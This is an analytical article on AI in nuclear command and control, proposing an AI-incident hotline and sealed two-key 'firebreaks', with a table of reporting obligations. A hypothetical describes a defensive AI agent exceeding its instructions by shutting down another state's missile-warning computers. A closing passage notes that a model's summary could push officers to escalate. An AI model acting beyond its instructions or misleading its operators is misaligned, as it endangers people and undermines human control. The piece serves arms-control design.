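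The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, has drawn up a longer list of confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear command, including joint statements renouncing certain uses and more resilient crisis communications. Its CATALINK project aims to create a hotline that several nuclear-armed states could share. Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", devices in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation.

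Jiang's hotline and Kimball's firebreaks are the easiest of these to turn into specific obligations. The details in this table are illustrative because negotiators would have to settle them.

| | Hotline for AI incidents | Notices about firebreaks |
|---|---|---|
| What each side reports | An AI system under its control has entered or disrupted the other's command networks or vital infrastructure | Which links between AI systems and nuclear forces have a firebreak, and any failure or removal |
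| Who reports it | A duty officer in a centre that is always staffed, with authority to send a first message alone | The agency that runs the nuclear command network, through a risk reduction centre |
| How fast | First message within 15 minutes of discovery, an update within an hour, a written account within three days | 30 days before a planned removal; within 24 hours of repairing a failure |
| With what proof | Network addresses, times and an announced moment at which the system will stop | Joint examination of the design, then seals that inspectors check |

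Suppose one of Arland's defensive AI agents traces an intruder back into Brenia and begins shutting down computers that carry missile warnings. Arland's duty officer sends a message that the agent has exceeded its instructions, that the cause is still being investigated, and that technicians will cut its connection at 14:20. At 14:20 Brenia's engineers see the traffic stop. This is decent evidence that Arland controls the agent and wants the disruption to end, but not that the attack was an accident, because a deliberate attacker who had already learned what he wanted could send the same message and cut the connection on time.

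The speed of the first message therefore affects what silence means as well as what the message contains. Imagine 100 such intrusions, of which 90 are accidents and 10 are deliberate, and suppose that attackers send a false apology half the time. If duty officers report 80 per cent of accidents promptly, Brenia receives 72 honest messages and 5 false ones, so an intrusion with a message has about a 6 per cent chance of being deliberate. Without a message, the chance is 5 in 23, or about 22 per cent. If officials instead have to wait for their leaders and report only 30 per cent of accidents in time, the chance is about 16 per cent with a message and 7 per cent without one. A prompt apology is then stronger evidence of an attack than silence is, because attackers prepare their apologies in advance and are not delayed.

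China may be slow to reply in a crisis. Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, notes that Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. For Jiang's hotline to work, Beijing would have to let a fairly junior officer send at least a standard first message on his own authority. Beijing might accept this more easily if the message were a form with a few permitted phrases, such as "unauthorised" or "under investigation".

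In one possible design for a firebreak, a sealed device sits between the staff network and the system that raises the alert level of the missile forces. It lets nothing through unless two officers turn physical keys, so an AI agent on the staff network can draft an order to raise the alert level but cannot send it on its own. Brenia could show Arland's engineers the design and an identical copy of the device. Inspectors could later check the seal on the installed device without reading any messages, as they could with a one-way data link.

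If Arland had to give notice as soon as a firebreak failed, Brenia and anyone listening to the channel would know exactly when a false order could pass through. A report within 24 hours of the repair avoids this, but Brenia then depends on Arland to admit the failure at all. Announcing a planned removal in advance is less sensitive and lets Brenia ask why. If inspectors find a broken seal that Arland never reported, they can raise a definite violation.

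If a model's summary convinced the two officers that an attack was under way, a firebreak would not stop them from turning their keys. The hotline would not help much either, because Arland's leaders would not know that they had an AI incident to report.
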